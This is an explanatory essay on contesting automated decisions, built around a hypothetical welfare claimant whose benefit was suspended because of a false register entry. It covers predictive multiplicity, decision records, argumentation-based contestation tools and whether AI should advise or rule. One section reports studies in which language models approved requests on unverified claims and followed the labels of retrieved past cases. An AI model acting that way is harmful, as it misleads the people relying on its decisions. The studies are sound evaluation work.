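Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but decide some people's cases differently, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. The differences can come from the training data, the settings or the random numbers used in training. Freiesleben and colleagues measure predictive multiplicity for one person by taking the share of equally good models that decide each way and reporting the smaller share. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the same quantity the *conflict ratio*. It ranges from 0, when every model agrees, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

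Suppose the agency runs 20 equally good models on Ms A.'s file, and 13 suspend her while 7 do not. The shares are 0.65 and 0.35, so the measure is 0.35.

We assume for now that the facts on file are correct. If they warrant a suspension, the 7 models that clear her are wrong. If they don't, the 13 that suspend her are wrong. Either way, at least 7 of the 20 models are wrong about her, so one drawn at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong.

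This figure is not the chance that her suspension is wrong. The agency's own model suspended her, so it is right in the first case and wrong in the second, and the split can't be used to tell how likely each case is. The figure is also rough because it comes from only 20 models. Among all the models the agency could have built, the share that would clear her could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

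The result doesn't apply to Ms A.'s case because the facts on file are wrong. All 20 models used the same false register entry. Even if all of them had output a suspension, giving a measure of 0, the suspension would still have been wrong. The agency should correct her data before it looks for disagreement among the models.

The amount of disagreement also depends on how an organisation builds its set of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 253 models to predict from US survey data whether people had jobs. The models disagreed less when they all learned from the same sample than when each learned from a resampled version. A small set can reveal most of the disagreement if it is varied. On a dataset of US criminal defendants, 500 models disagreed about 48% of people, while the more than two million models found by an exhaustive search disagreed about 52%.

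In these experiments on US survey data, models counted as equally good if their accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best one's. A bank could reasonably object to having its model compared with one that much worse. Freiesleben and colleagues instead define the set as models that the organisation's own selection process could have produced. They add that the organisation should draw these models without regard to the person's data, so that it can't pick ones that agree with its decision.

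Models can still disagree under a stricter standard. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to predict reoffending. They built 78 alternative models whose training performance was within about one percentage point of the best. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the prisoners released in 2019. They disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold.

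Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because it automatically grants what a successful objection would have achieved. Compared with a single model of the same general type, it reduced the share of non-reoffenders rated as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend this trade-off for punitive decisions, where overestimating the risk harms the person being assessed.

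Under this policy, a single dissenting model out of 20 would clear Ms A. Adding a model can only lower a person's score or leave it unchanged, so the outcome would depend partly on how many models the agency chose to store. Frohnapfel and colleagues more cautiously recommend keeping a few alternative models and involving a person when they disagree strongly. This suits the agency better, because a measure of 0.35 shows that the choice of model may have decided her case, but not that she is innocent. That is a good reason to look at the case again. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and treat disagreement between models as one kind of evidence that can justify reversing a decision.

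### Challenges to the rule or threshold

Freiesleben and colleagues take the organisation's aims and threshold as given, so their scheme leaves out some objections Ms A. might want to make. If the scores were accurate probabilities, 40 of every 100 people who scored exactly 0.60 would be innocent. Even if the agency had applied its threshold perfectly, she could fairly ask who decided this was acceptable.

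She could also argue that the agency misapplied its rule, which concerns claimants who conceal a partner. A score of 0.71 is a prediction, and a register entry shows at most where somebody lives. Neither establishes that she concealed anything.

Discrimination is a further ground for challenging a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make accurate predictions and still discriminate, for instance because its data reflect past discrimination. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Am I Being Treated Fairly?*, argue that people should have a right to the information they need to find out whether a model discriminates. They observe that most fairness tools help developers rather than the people affected.

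If the register is slow to record separations, the agency may wrongly suspend recently separated people more often than others. Ms A. couldn't see this pattern in her own file. She would need error rates for different groups, which the agency is much better placed to calculate. The reviewer handling her file may also lack the authority to change the threshold, so the agency has to send such objections to someone who has it.

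### What the decision record must hold

A *decision record* contains the stored inputs, software version, rule, authority and reasons behind one decision. Brandes determines what the record needs by imagining one item missing and asking what a reader could no longer do. The reader should be able to explain the decision, see how far it extends, derive it again and challenge it. A challenge needs a target, such as the material or rule the organisation used, and a route, meaning a place to send it and the grounds that someone there will consider.

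The table applies this approach to Ms A.'s case.

| Ground | What the agency must keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Every value used, with its source and date, and a working copy of the software version | Nobody can show that the register entry caused the suspension |
| Overlooked fact | A list of the facts considered, and any evidence she sent earlier | The agency can say that it already took her letter into account |
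| Disagreement among models | The alternative models, how the agency chose them, and their results for her file | She can't show that an equally good model would have cleared her |
| Misapplied rule | The rule as it stood that day, and the reasons for applying it to her | She can't show that nobody established concealment |
| Unacceptable rule or threshold | Who set it, with what authority, for what reasons and with what expected errors | She can't test the reasons for choosing 0.60 |
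| Discrimination | Test results and later error rates for different groups | Her case looks like an isolated mistake |

The record also has to state who or what made the decision, and where and by when she can challenge it.

Some of this material has to date from before the agency decided her case. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, recommend keeping records from a system's commissioning and development as well as from its operation and any later investigation. Without the earlier records, Ms A. might have a complete account of her suspension but no way to find out why the threshold was chosen.

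One missing item can defeat a sound challenge. Suppose the agency stores her score but not the inputs behind it. By the time the reviewer opens her case, her former partner is no longer on the register. The reviewer sees no error there and can't tell what produced the 0.71. He might restore her benefit from that day but refuse to repay what she lost, because nothing shows that the agency was using a false entry when it suspended her benefit.

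Or suppose the agency keeps the inputs but replaces the software without saving the old version. The reviewer removes the partner and runs the new version, which gives her 0.63 because it puts more weight on her irregular income, so he upholds the suspension. The old version would have given her 0.38, and the agency would have had no reason to suspend her.

The agency also has to write down its reasons when it makes the decision. Brandes draws here on US administrative law, where courts judge an agency's action by the grounds it gave when it acted. If Ms A. disproves the register entry and the agency replies that it was really worried about undeclared savings, a dated record would show that this reason is new. The agency might be allowed to investigate her savings, but it couldn't use them to defend the original suspension.

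Existing records are often incomplete. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, one from each platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked its grades. The sample is small, and platforms may tell their users more than they file. For example, the law requires platforms to tell users how to challenge a decision, but the database has no field for this.

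A complete record can also be false. Software can check that every field has an entry and that the dates are consistent, but it can't verify from the record alone that the entries are true. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing. To guard against this, a reviewer needs evidence that the agency doesn't control, such as the register keeper's own log of changes to Ms A.'s entry.

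*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) notes that logging individual decisions is expensive and that privacy law generally requires organisations to delete personal data as soon as possible after using it. The agency can't save money by keeping records only for people who challenge, because it doesn't know in advance which 2,600 of the 100,000 will do so. It needs to keep every record at least until the deadlines for challenges and appeals have passed. After that, it can delete the personal data and keep the software versions, the reasons for the threshold and the error rates for each group.

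## How justification systems weigh a challenge

Ms A. has sent the agency her former partner's new tenancy agreement, but the address register still lists the partner at her home. A justification system can weigh conflicting reasons like these and work out which side they favour. It relies on rules, definitions and priorities that people have chosen beforehand, and different choices can reverse the result on the same evidence.

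### Algocate

Henin and Le Métayer designed Algocate, an interactive tool centred on norms, the rules or standards that a decision ought to meet. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, people contest or defend a decision by referring to these norms, and the tool generates evidence for each side.

With a tool of this kind, Ms A. would have to tie her challenge to a norm, such as the agency's rule against concealing a partner who lives with the claimant, rather than just say that her suspension is unfair. The register entry is evidence that the rule allows her suspension and the tenancy agreement is evidence that it doesn't, so the tool also needs a ranking that shows which is stronger.

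Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but the tool is hard to use in practice, because it requires a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. For the agency's rule, someone would have to define "partner", "lives with" and "conceals" precisely enough for software to apply them, and then add the exceptions. They would have to decide, for example, whether a claimant conceals a partner if her letter to the agency went missing, and whether a partner who spends six months in hospital still lives with her. If the agency overlooks a case like this, the software will apply the general rule without any sign that an exception might be missing.

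Ranking the arguments is no easier. A tenancy agreement might outweigh a three-year-old register entry but not one from last week. With five kinds of document, the agency has ten pairs to compare. If it also divides each kind into three age bands, it has 15 categories and 105 pairs.

The objection is weaker against a tool that only lists reasons, because a reviewer can supply a missing exception. A tool that declares a winner needs the full rules and the ranking.

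### Checking a decision against a specification

*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposed a narrower test. An organisation would write a formal specification, called a compliance contract, of what its system must and must not do. When someone contests a decision, the organisation would check whether the system's behaviour in that case complied with the contract. This check does not require anyone to understand how the model works.

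Lawyers and developers list the laws and policies that apply, then turn vague requirements into ones a computer can check. Programmers write these requirements in a rule-based language. The organisation then discusses the resulting contract with its staff and, where possible, with users and regulators. A regulator's approval is especially valuable because showing that the organisation kept to an approved contract would be enough to dismiss a complaint.

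Aler Tubella and colleagues illustrate this with Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The airline told Germany's competition authority that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The authority rejected this excuse but cleared Lufthansa because the cheaper seats had sold out and prices in each tier were comparable to those of earlier years. To make "comparable" checkable, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest a rule that a tier's price range must not differ by more than 30% from its average on the same route and day over the previous five years.

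The 30% limit is a human choice. A 20% limit would be a reasonable reading of "comparable" too, and it could rule out fares that the 30% limit allows. The suggested rule also treats a 40% price cut as a violation, although passengers were complaining about increases. Mistakes like this are easy to make when translating a legal standard into a formula, and the software will enforce them along with the rest of the rule.

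Checking every decision against the contract could be slow and expensive, so Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that organisations may prefer to check only contested ones. At Ms A.'s agency, the 9,200 wrongful suspensions that nobody challenges would then go unchecked.

They expect the method to work best where the rules are clear, concern the system's own behaviour and depend little on the outside world. Ms A.'s case depends heavily on it. Suppose the contract allows a suspension when the score exceeds 0.60 and the software has used the latest register entry. Her suspension would pass the check, because her score was 0.71 and the false entry was the latest one. The check would catch the fault only if the contract also contained a suitable duty, such as asking claimants to confirm a register entry before relying on it.

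### Contesting as a dialogue

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) treats a challenge as a dialogue between the affected person and a representative of the organisation. It draws on *formal argumentation*, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a set of arguments, records which ones conflict, and calculates which conclusions survive. The table gives the paper's examples of the kinds of argument a person might use, applied to Ms A's case.

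| Kind of argument | What Ms A. might argue |
|---|---|
| Value | It is unfair to stop a payment before asking the claimant anything |
| Norm | The rule requires concealment, and the agency has not shown any |
| Factual error | The register is wrong, and the tenancy agreement proves it |
| Wrong or misapplied norm | The agency should have used its rule on changes of circumstances |
| Misplaced "counts as" | A shared registered address does not count as living together |
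| Similarity | The agency kept paying someone with the same facts on file |
| Counterexample | Suspension was not the only way to prevent overpayment, because the agency could have asked for proof |

The list is only illustrative. Dignum and colleagues note that an institution wanting a computer to arbitrate, or help arbitrate, must set a strict list of the arguments and evidence it allows. They add that people should perhaps be able to contest that list too.

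Each argument has a premise and a conclusion and takes one of three forms. A *supposition* asserts a conclusion without evidence, such as "Your loan should be rejected." The other party can answer it by supposing the opposite, which amounts to asking why. An *association* derives a conclusion from other claims, as in "You cannot have a youth loan, because you are over 18." A *perception* rests on an observed fact, such as the age on an identity card. Suppositions are the weakest form and perceptions the strongest. The ranking among associations depends on context.

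Some of their examples form a short dialogue. A bank refuses a youth loan because the applicant is over 18. The applicant replies that he qualifies because he is under 25 and unemployed. If the bank's conditions contain an exception for such people, his argument is stronger and the refusal is no longer justified. The bank then points out that his identity card shows he is 26. This defeats his premise that he is under 25, so the bank's first argument succeeds again.

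Once made, an argument remains part of the dialogue. Let Fₖ be the set of all arguments made up to and including move k. Each move by the representative must make the decision follow from Fₖ, and each move by the affected person must stop it from following. The dialogue ends when one party can't make such a move. The challenge succeeds if that party is the representative and fails if it is the affected person.

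All the dialogues that could arise from one decision form a *deliberation argument tree*. The contested decision is at the root, each branch is one possible dialogue, and each leaf can record what the parties must or may do afterwards, such as repaying Ms A. the money she lost. If each party always had three possible replies, six moves would produce 729 (3⁶) branches. Before using the system, an agency could search the tree for branches on which a claimant with a good case loses.

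In Fan and Toni's *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, one function determines which moves are legal and another determines the outcome. Fan and Toni prove a formal connection between these dialogues and established argumentation methods. Such a proof can show that the outcome follows correctly from the arguments and the protocol, but not that the protocol was fair or that anyone's evidence was true.

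### A prototype arbitrator

Loizos Michael, who worked with Dignum on the dialogue framework, had already built a prototype arbitrator with Christodoulos Ioannou in 2024. It handles one scripted dispute between a woman and the bank that rejected her loan application. Every argument has a numerical priority, and when two arguments conflict, the one with the higher priority wins. Suppositions have a priority of 0, associations 11 to 19, and perceptions 21 to 28. The arbitrator uses these priorities, but the two parties may not know them.

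After each move, the software works out what follows from the arguments so far. The arbitrator upholds the rejection if it follows from them and dismisses it if the opposite follows. If neither follows, the bank has to give another reason or lose.

The bank begins by citing the applicant's low credit score and high caregiving obligations, and the arbitrator upholds the rejection. The applicant replies that she is a good customer with an old account and frequent transactions. Her argument outranks the bank's, so the arbitrator dismisses the rejection until the bank answers that her balance has been low for more than a year. She then corrects her credit score from 582 to 590. The correction leaves the bank without support for only one move, because any score under 600 still counts as low.

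She then asks why the bank thinks her caregiving obligations are high. The bank answers that she is female and has two children. The rejection now stands under the prototype's priorities. She objects that gender should not determine caregiving obligations, and the bank again lacks support for its decision.

The arbitrator evaluates only the arguments that somebody has made, so an applicant who doesn't know that a reason is improper can lose because of it. If the applicant in this example had not objected, the arbitrator would have upheld a rejection that openly relied on her sex. Her success also depended on how the system's builders encoded her objection. It is a claim about what the bank ought to do, but they encoded it as a perceived fact with priority 26. The bank's argument linking gender to caregiving has priority 18, and she would have lost if the two priorities had been reversed.

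The parties can write in ordinary language. At first, the prototype matched fixed sentences to formal expressions. The builders then used ChatGPT-4o to find the closest expression when someone worded an argument differently. They report high accuracy but give no figures. Users could rephrase the scripted arguments but not introduce new ones. Newer language models would probably be better at translating arguments into formal expressions, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each argument.

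### Changing the system as well as the decision

A successful challenge might also show that the software needs to change. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues argue that a contestable system must be able to explain itself and correct its faults, and that the person contesting it must be able to produce grounds for the challenge. The two must also be able to interact, so that the person can object to an explanation and the system can respond with a further one.

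People can contest a model's output about one person, the reasoning that led to that output, or the model as a whole. Leofante and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. An applicant who took a break for training could contest her refusal with evidence that her employer encouraged the break. Another who took parental leave could contest the reasoning because it counts parental leave as a career break. A regulator could contest the definition as it applies to all applicants. The bank could respond by adding exceptions for training and parental leave to its rule.

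To contest the reasoning, a person needs to see the rule that was applied, not just a list of influential inputs. If the bank says only that career breaks counted against the second applicant, she doesn't know that it considers her employment interrupted, so she can't argue that its definition of interrupted employment is biased.

Leofante and colleagues think *computational argumentation*, their term for the field that includes formal argumentation, is uniquely suited to all of this. Researchers have already used it to explain models, revise sets of rules and structure dialogues, so the same arguments could serve all three purposes. For example, an objection to the career-break rule could appear in the explanation, decide the outcome of the dialogue and become an exception in the revised rule.

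Their evidence comes mostly from separate projects, however, and they acknowledge that combining these into a complete system will take considerable engineering. Modern AI systems may also need much larger argumentation software. The method is easiest to apply to models that already consist of rules. For a neural network, someone first has to extract arguments that reflect what the network does. If the extraction is inaccurate, the parties will argue about reasons that played no part in the decision.

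They also set aside challenges to the input as trivial, because correcting an input doesn't require changing the model. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve the model, but Ms A.'s main issue is the input. Showing that it is wrong requires evidence, a ranking of that evidence and someone willing to accept it.

Language models could remove some of the work that makes Algocate hard to use. Leofante and colleagues cite Gabriel Freedman and others' 2024 research on "argumentative" language models, in which a language model generates arguments about a claim and a formal procedure weighs them. The agency would not have to write down every possible argument in advance, but it would still need a source for each argument's strength. If the language model also supplies the strengths, small differences in its scores can decide a case.

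Suppose such a system gives the claim "the partner lives with Ms A." a starting value of 0.5. It then subtracts the strength of the argument against the claim from the strength of the argument for it, and adds half the result to the starting value. If the language model scores the register at 0.8 and the tenancy agreement at 0.7, the claim ends at 0.55 and the system accepts it. If it scores the tenancy agreement at 0.9, the claim ends at 0.45 and the system rejects it. Ms A. could check this arithmetic and dispute the 0.7, which she couldn't do if she saw only the verdict. But the formula doesn't show why the tenancy agreement deserved 0.7, and any reason the language model gives might not be what produced the score.

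### Ms A.'s challenge as a dialogue

In the form Dignum and colleagues describe, the agency starts by supposing that the suspension is right. Ms A. supposes the opposite, so the agency has to give a reason. It cites its rule about claimants who conceal a live-in partner. The rule has two premises, that the partner lives with her and that she concealed this. For now, the agency only supposes that both are true.

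When she disputes the first premise, the agency cites the register. Nobody denies that the register lists the partner at her address, so this fact is a perception. To conclude that the partner actually lives there, the agency also needs the association that people live where the register lists them. The suspension stands once the agency adds this association.

Ms A. produces the tenancy agreement, which names her former partner as the tenant of another flat from before the suspension. She adds her own association, that people live in the homes they rent.

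The register lists the partner at Ms A.'s address and the tenancy agreement names the partner as tenant elsewhere, so both perceptions are true. The conflict is between the two associations, so the rule that perceptions are strongest doesn't resolve it, and somebody has to have ranked the associations. If her association, based on the tenancy agreement, ranks higher, the suspension loses its support. But if the agency's programmers had encoded "the partner lives with Ms A." as a fact perceived from the register, her association could not have defeated it.

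The agency now invokes a presumption that a register entry is correct until the body that keeps the register amends it. This argument about strength ranks the register above the tenancy agreement. Ms A. might reply that the presumption should not apply when a signed document contradicts the entry. She can do so only if the list of admitted arguments includes objections to the agency's presumptions.

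If the list doesn't include them, she can still deny the second premise, that she concealed something. The agency has never shown this, so it would have to produce evidence or lose. But an arbitrator that considers only the arguments people make will not suggest this denial to her, and a claimant focused on proving where her former partner lives could easily overlook it.

If she argues only about where the partner lives, the result depends on three choices that people made before she complained.

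| Choice | Allows the benefit to resume | Keeps the suspension in place |
|---|---|---|
| Which evidence to admit | Tenancy agreements can show where someone lives | Only the register can show where someone lives |
| How to rank it | A later tenancy agreement outranks the register entry | The register prevails until its keeper amends it |
| What "living together" means | Actually sharing a home | Having the same registered address |

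The three choices have two options each, which makes eight combinations. Her former partner has moved out in all eight, but the tenancy agreement restores her benefit in only one.

The agency may have a good reason for its presumption. Most challenges come from people it rightly suspended, and if any tenancy agreement outranked the register, some of them could win by renting a cheap room that nobody uses. A presumption that no document can rebut prevents this, but it also means that everyone whose register entry is out of date loses. The agency could instead let a later tenancy agreement override the register once the landlord confirms that the tenant has moved in, which takes one telephone call and would work for Ms A.

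The meaning of "living together" needs similar care. A partner might rent a separate flat but spend five nights a week with the claimant. A separated couple might share an address because neither can afford to leave. Neither the register nor a tenancy agreement resolves these cases, and a definition that software can easily check, such as a shared registered address, would misclassify both.

Dignum and colleagues let the parties dispute the strength of arguments as well as the facts. The software needs a further ranking to settle a dispute about strength, but someone could dispute that ranking too, so a person eventually has to decide.

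## Choosing whether the tool advises or rules

The same software can produce a recommendation or a decision. Tajouri and colleagues define a decision as something that changes how an organisation allocates resources. Suppose the tool's output is that Ms A.'s benefit should resume. If the tool only advises, she waits until a reviewer agrees. If it rules, her payments restart that day, but nobody in the agency checks the ruling for mistakes.

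Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate, as Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, fits the advisory role better, because it produces evidence that someone else could use to rule. But Henin and Le Métayer's general view that decisions must be justifiable and contestable doesn't exclude automatic rulings. A tool could refuse Ms A.'s challenge, cite the rule and the evidence, and let her contest the refusal.

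An argument that a person must make the final decision needs further premises. Supporters of advice-only tools argue that written rules are incomplete, that the organisation would be writing the rules for judging itself, that someone must be accountable for the outcome, and that being heard by a person matters in itself.

### Incomplete rules

No agency can foresee every case its rules must cover. Deciding whether a partner in hospital still "lives with" the claimant, for example, takes judgement.

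This premise was stronger before language models. A current model can read a tenancy agreement and a covering letter and apply a loosely worded rule to a situation nobody foresaw. Human reviewers also work with incomplete rules, and they disagree about them. So whether the judgement has to be human is now partly an empirical question.

In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on routine requests, such as insurance claims, that the written criteria clearly ruled out because one required item was missing. Customers then made unverified statements that, if true, would have met the missing requirement. Several models wrongly approved some of these requests, while the strongest model tested approved none. That model had helped to select the test cases, which may have made its result look better. At Ms A.'s agency, a weaker model might restore the benefit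 of anyone who wrote that their partner had left.

Close calls are harder. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model decides when it sees similar past cases alongside the policy. In one test request, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without past cases, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six runs. It never approved the refund when it also saw three similar requests labelled "deny", and always did when the same three were labelled "approve".

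Switching the labels on past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points across 65 close cases, drawn up under the policies of nine companies and public bodies. The effect fell to about 22 points when the model was told that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria. Three smaller Claude and GPT models also followed the labels, but the largest ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not.

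The facts of the past cases influenced all six Claude and GPT models, though, even without labels. The models approved 13 to 41 points fewer requests after seeing past cases that deserved approval than after seeing ones that deserved denial. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water in a holiday flat seems minor compared with having no running water.

Most of these past cases were near-copies of the request, and an agency's archive would seldom contain such close matches. When a search program chose cases from a store without near-copies, the effect was weaker, but reversing the labels still moved DeepSeek's decisions by about 16 points. The researchers also chose requests that the policies mostly didn't settle, so a changed answer was not necessarily wrong. Even so, Ms A. could reasonably object if her benefit depended on which other files the software happened to retrieve. The agency's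 archive would also include wrongful suspensions that its reviewers had upheld, and a tool that followed the labels on those cases would repeat the mistakes.

The argument from incomplete rules is therefore weak for clear cases and strong models. It is still persuasive for close calls, although human reviewers also judge cases by comparing them with the last few they saw.

Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022) argue in *What is legitimate decision support?* that legitimate support needs a justification that convinces the people concerned and that comes from an active search for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. An arbitrator that considers only the arguments people submit does not meet this requirement. Designers could make a tool look for missing arguments whether it advises or rules, but a ruling tool needs them more because no reviewer will supply what it misses.

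### An organisation that writes the rules for judging itself

Ms A.'s agency is a party to the dispute. If it also decides what evidence the tool accepts, how the tool ranks that evidence and what "living together" means, it can decide the outcome of most challenges before anyone makes them. Binns argues that people can't be expected to abide by the outputs of algorithms whose standards they may reasonably reject.

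In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) makes a similar point about private companies that imitate courts. His main example is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts. He thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company having so much power over public debate.

However, a human reviewer at the agency works for the same party and applies the same rules. If it's unfair to presume that the register is correct, it's also unfair when the reviewer does it, so the objection counts against internal review in general. It would be better to have an outside body approve the rules, as Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest for their compliance contracts, or to let Ms A. appeal to a tribunal.

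Unlike a tool, a reviewer can notice that a rule is producing absurd results and refuse to apply it, or at least complain. If the tool rules on challenges, a manager could change how it ranks evidence and alter the outcome of every later challenge without persuading any staff. An agency that wants a tool to rule should therefore need outside approval for the tool's original rules and for any changes to them.

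### Somebody to answer for the outcome

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* describes accountability as a process that ends in a judgement, with sanctions and redress if the judgement is negative. A tool can't bear a sanction or feel pressure to avoid one, so on this view somebody else has to take responsibility for the ruling.

An organisation can answer for a tool's rulings just as it answers for its employees' mistakes. The Dutch regulator fined Uber for what its software did to drivers, and Uber could not avoid the fine by blaming the software.

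Adding a reviewer can make a decision harder to contest. Huang and Grote point out that when someone decides with a model's advice, the affected person also needs to understand how the decision-maker used that advice. Suppose the tool recommends upholding Ms A.'s suspension and the reviewer agrees. She can't tell whether he weighed the tenancy agreement or just accepted the recommendation. With an automatic ruling, she would have only one set of reasons to contest, provided the agency had recorded them.

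However, a tribunal can question a human reviewer, who may admit that he never opened the tenancy agreement, whereas a language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. This gives human review an advantage, but a modest one, because people also misremember their reasons or invent them afterwards.

### The right to a human decision

The last premise doesn't depend on people being better at the job. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, compare several theories of why people in court should be able to contest AI that assists the judge. In utilitarian theories, contestation is valuable because it corrects errors. In others, it is valuable even when it doesn't change the judgment, because it respects litigants' dignity. Some of these emphasize that litigants are rational, autonomous agents, and others that they are social beings in a relationship with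 the court. Metikoš and van Domselaar think this last, relational approach may protect contestation best.

On the utilitarian view, Ms A. should have a human reviewer only if he would correct enough additional errors, compared with a tool, to justify his cost. On a dignity-based view, the agency might wrong her by letting software dismiss her account of her own household, even if the software were right.

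Legal scholars disagree about whether this supports a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considered arguments from accuracy, from people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, from the quality of the state's reasoning, and from harm to others. He concluded that none justifies such a right and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

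Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson had defended human judgement a year earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, arguing that in a democracy, people who make decisions should also be subject to decisions of the same kind. Ms A.'s reviewer could one day lose his own benefit because of an out-of-date register entry. Software can't be in that position, so making it more accurate doesn't weaken the argument.

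Role reversal seems most important when a decision-maker has to judge blame or show mercy, and less important for establishing where Ms A.'s former partner lives. A human reviewer may also hardly listen to her, skimming her file and sending a standard letter. If waiting for a human review means three months without money, she could reasonably prefer an immediate automatic answer, as long as she can still reach a person if the answer is no.

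People may not accept a system even if it works well. Meinard and Tsoukiàs describe how New York's fire department commissioned the RAND Corporation around 1970 to study where to put the city's fire stations. The project succeeded technically, but political and trade union opposition made its solutions much less effective. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) describes how the UK's exam regulator used an algorithm to set students' grades in 2020 and dropped it after protests. One of the main criticisms was that students could not appeal.

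Abiri argues that people will accept a system's authority only if they can get a credible second look from someone impartial. This leaves open whether the second look must be human, but an automatic review that relies on the same data as the original decision is unlikely to seem credible to the person it refuses.

### How people judge human and automated review

People usually say they would rather have an algorithm's decision reviewed by a human than by another algorithm. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) investigated why in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. They theorised that people want some control over the process to improve their chances, and expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, people who generally wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review.

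This finding gives some support to each side. A reviewer's openness to influence is a virtue if he changes his mind after reading Ms A.'s tenancy agreement, but a fault if he gives in to whoever complains most eloquently. A preference based on hopes of a favourable result is weak evidence of which reviewer would be fairer.

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people to rate the fairness of government decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. The decisions were described as being made in ways that ranged from full human discretion to full automation. People rated fully automated decisions as the least fair and machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement as the fairest, above human discretion alone. This favours a tool that advises, although the study concerned first decisions, not reviews.

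The legal scholars Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch, by contrast, argue in *Worse Than Human?* (2022) that consumers prefer an algorithm to a human in a range of representative scenarios. According to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, people mostly chose whichever was cheaper, faster and more accurate. They were more likely to want a person when the stakes were higher, and they tended to stay with whichever option they received first.

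If an agency sends every challenge to a tool and lets people opt out, most may stay with the tool simply because it is the default, so the agency should be cautious about citing its own figures on how many people stay. Consumer surveys also offer less reassurance as the stakes rise, and losing a subsistence benefit is among the most serious consequences of an everyday administrative decision.

### The case for automatic rulings

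Metikoš and van Domselaar cite the phrase "better, faster, cheaper" as a summary of the argument for AI in courts. Speed matters a great deal to Ms A., who receives no benefit payments while she waits. A tool could answer her within minutes, while the agency may take a month. But a quick answer helps her mainly if it is favourable, since a quick refusal does little more than get her to a tribunal sooner.

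A review route that costs too much to staff tends to become slow or superficial. If a challenge takes two hours to review properly, the agency needs 5,200 hours of staff time a year for all 2,600 challenges, or about three full-time jobs. If it employs only one reviewer, he will have about 40 minutes for each file, and many claimants will get only a superficial human review.

Supporters of automation also value consistency. Two reviewers might disagree about Ms A.'s tenancy agreement, but a fixed set of rules always gives the same result for the same evidence. However, a flawed rule repeats the same mistake, whereas a mixed group of reviewers would probably have decided in favour of some people with an out-of-date register entry. Software isn't always consistent either. The DeepSeek model approved the same hot-water complaint three times and refused it three times.

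The hardest objection for supporters of human review to answer is that reviewers may not supervise the tool effectively. The CNIL's *Human supervision and decision-support* (2024) identifies two main obstacles: people's biases in how far they trust a system, and the difficulty of seeing why it made a suggestion. If reviewers nearly always follow the tool, an advice-only arrangement produces the same mistakes as an automatic one, but later and at greater expense.

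Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) observe in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that people often prefer human forecasters and decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them. This is a good reason not to assume that adding a person makes a decision more accurate. But their claim is about forecasting and choosing the best way to reach a specified goal, whereas Ms A.'s challenge is partly about whether the facts on file are true and partly about what the rule means. A reviewer can telephone the landlord, while a tool that can't make enquiries has to decide from a file that may be wrong, however good it is at forecasting.

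### AI arbitration services

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. In September 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) announced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes, to launch that November. AAA-ICDR (2025) said it had trained the system on arbitrators' reasoning in earlier construction cases.

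Despite its name, the system only advises. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* calls it a supervised workflow. The system summarises the claims, the parties comment on its summaries, and it drafts an award. A human arbitrator then examines the reasoning and revises the result if necessary, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The service covers only two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, and both parties must agree to use it.

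Much of the benefit is speed. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, AAA-ICDR expects a typical low-value case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. This forecast comes from the organisation selling the service, but it suggests that a tool can save a lot of time without making the final decision. Aceris Law reported plans to extend the service to insurance disputes in 2026. It also cautioned that the assurances of fairness rest largely on confidence in the institution rather than on independent scrutiny.

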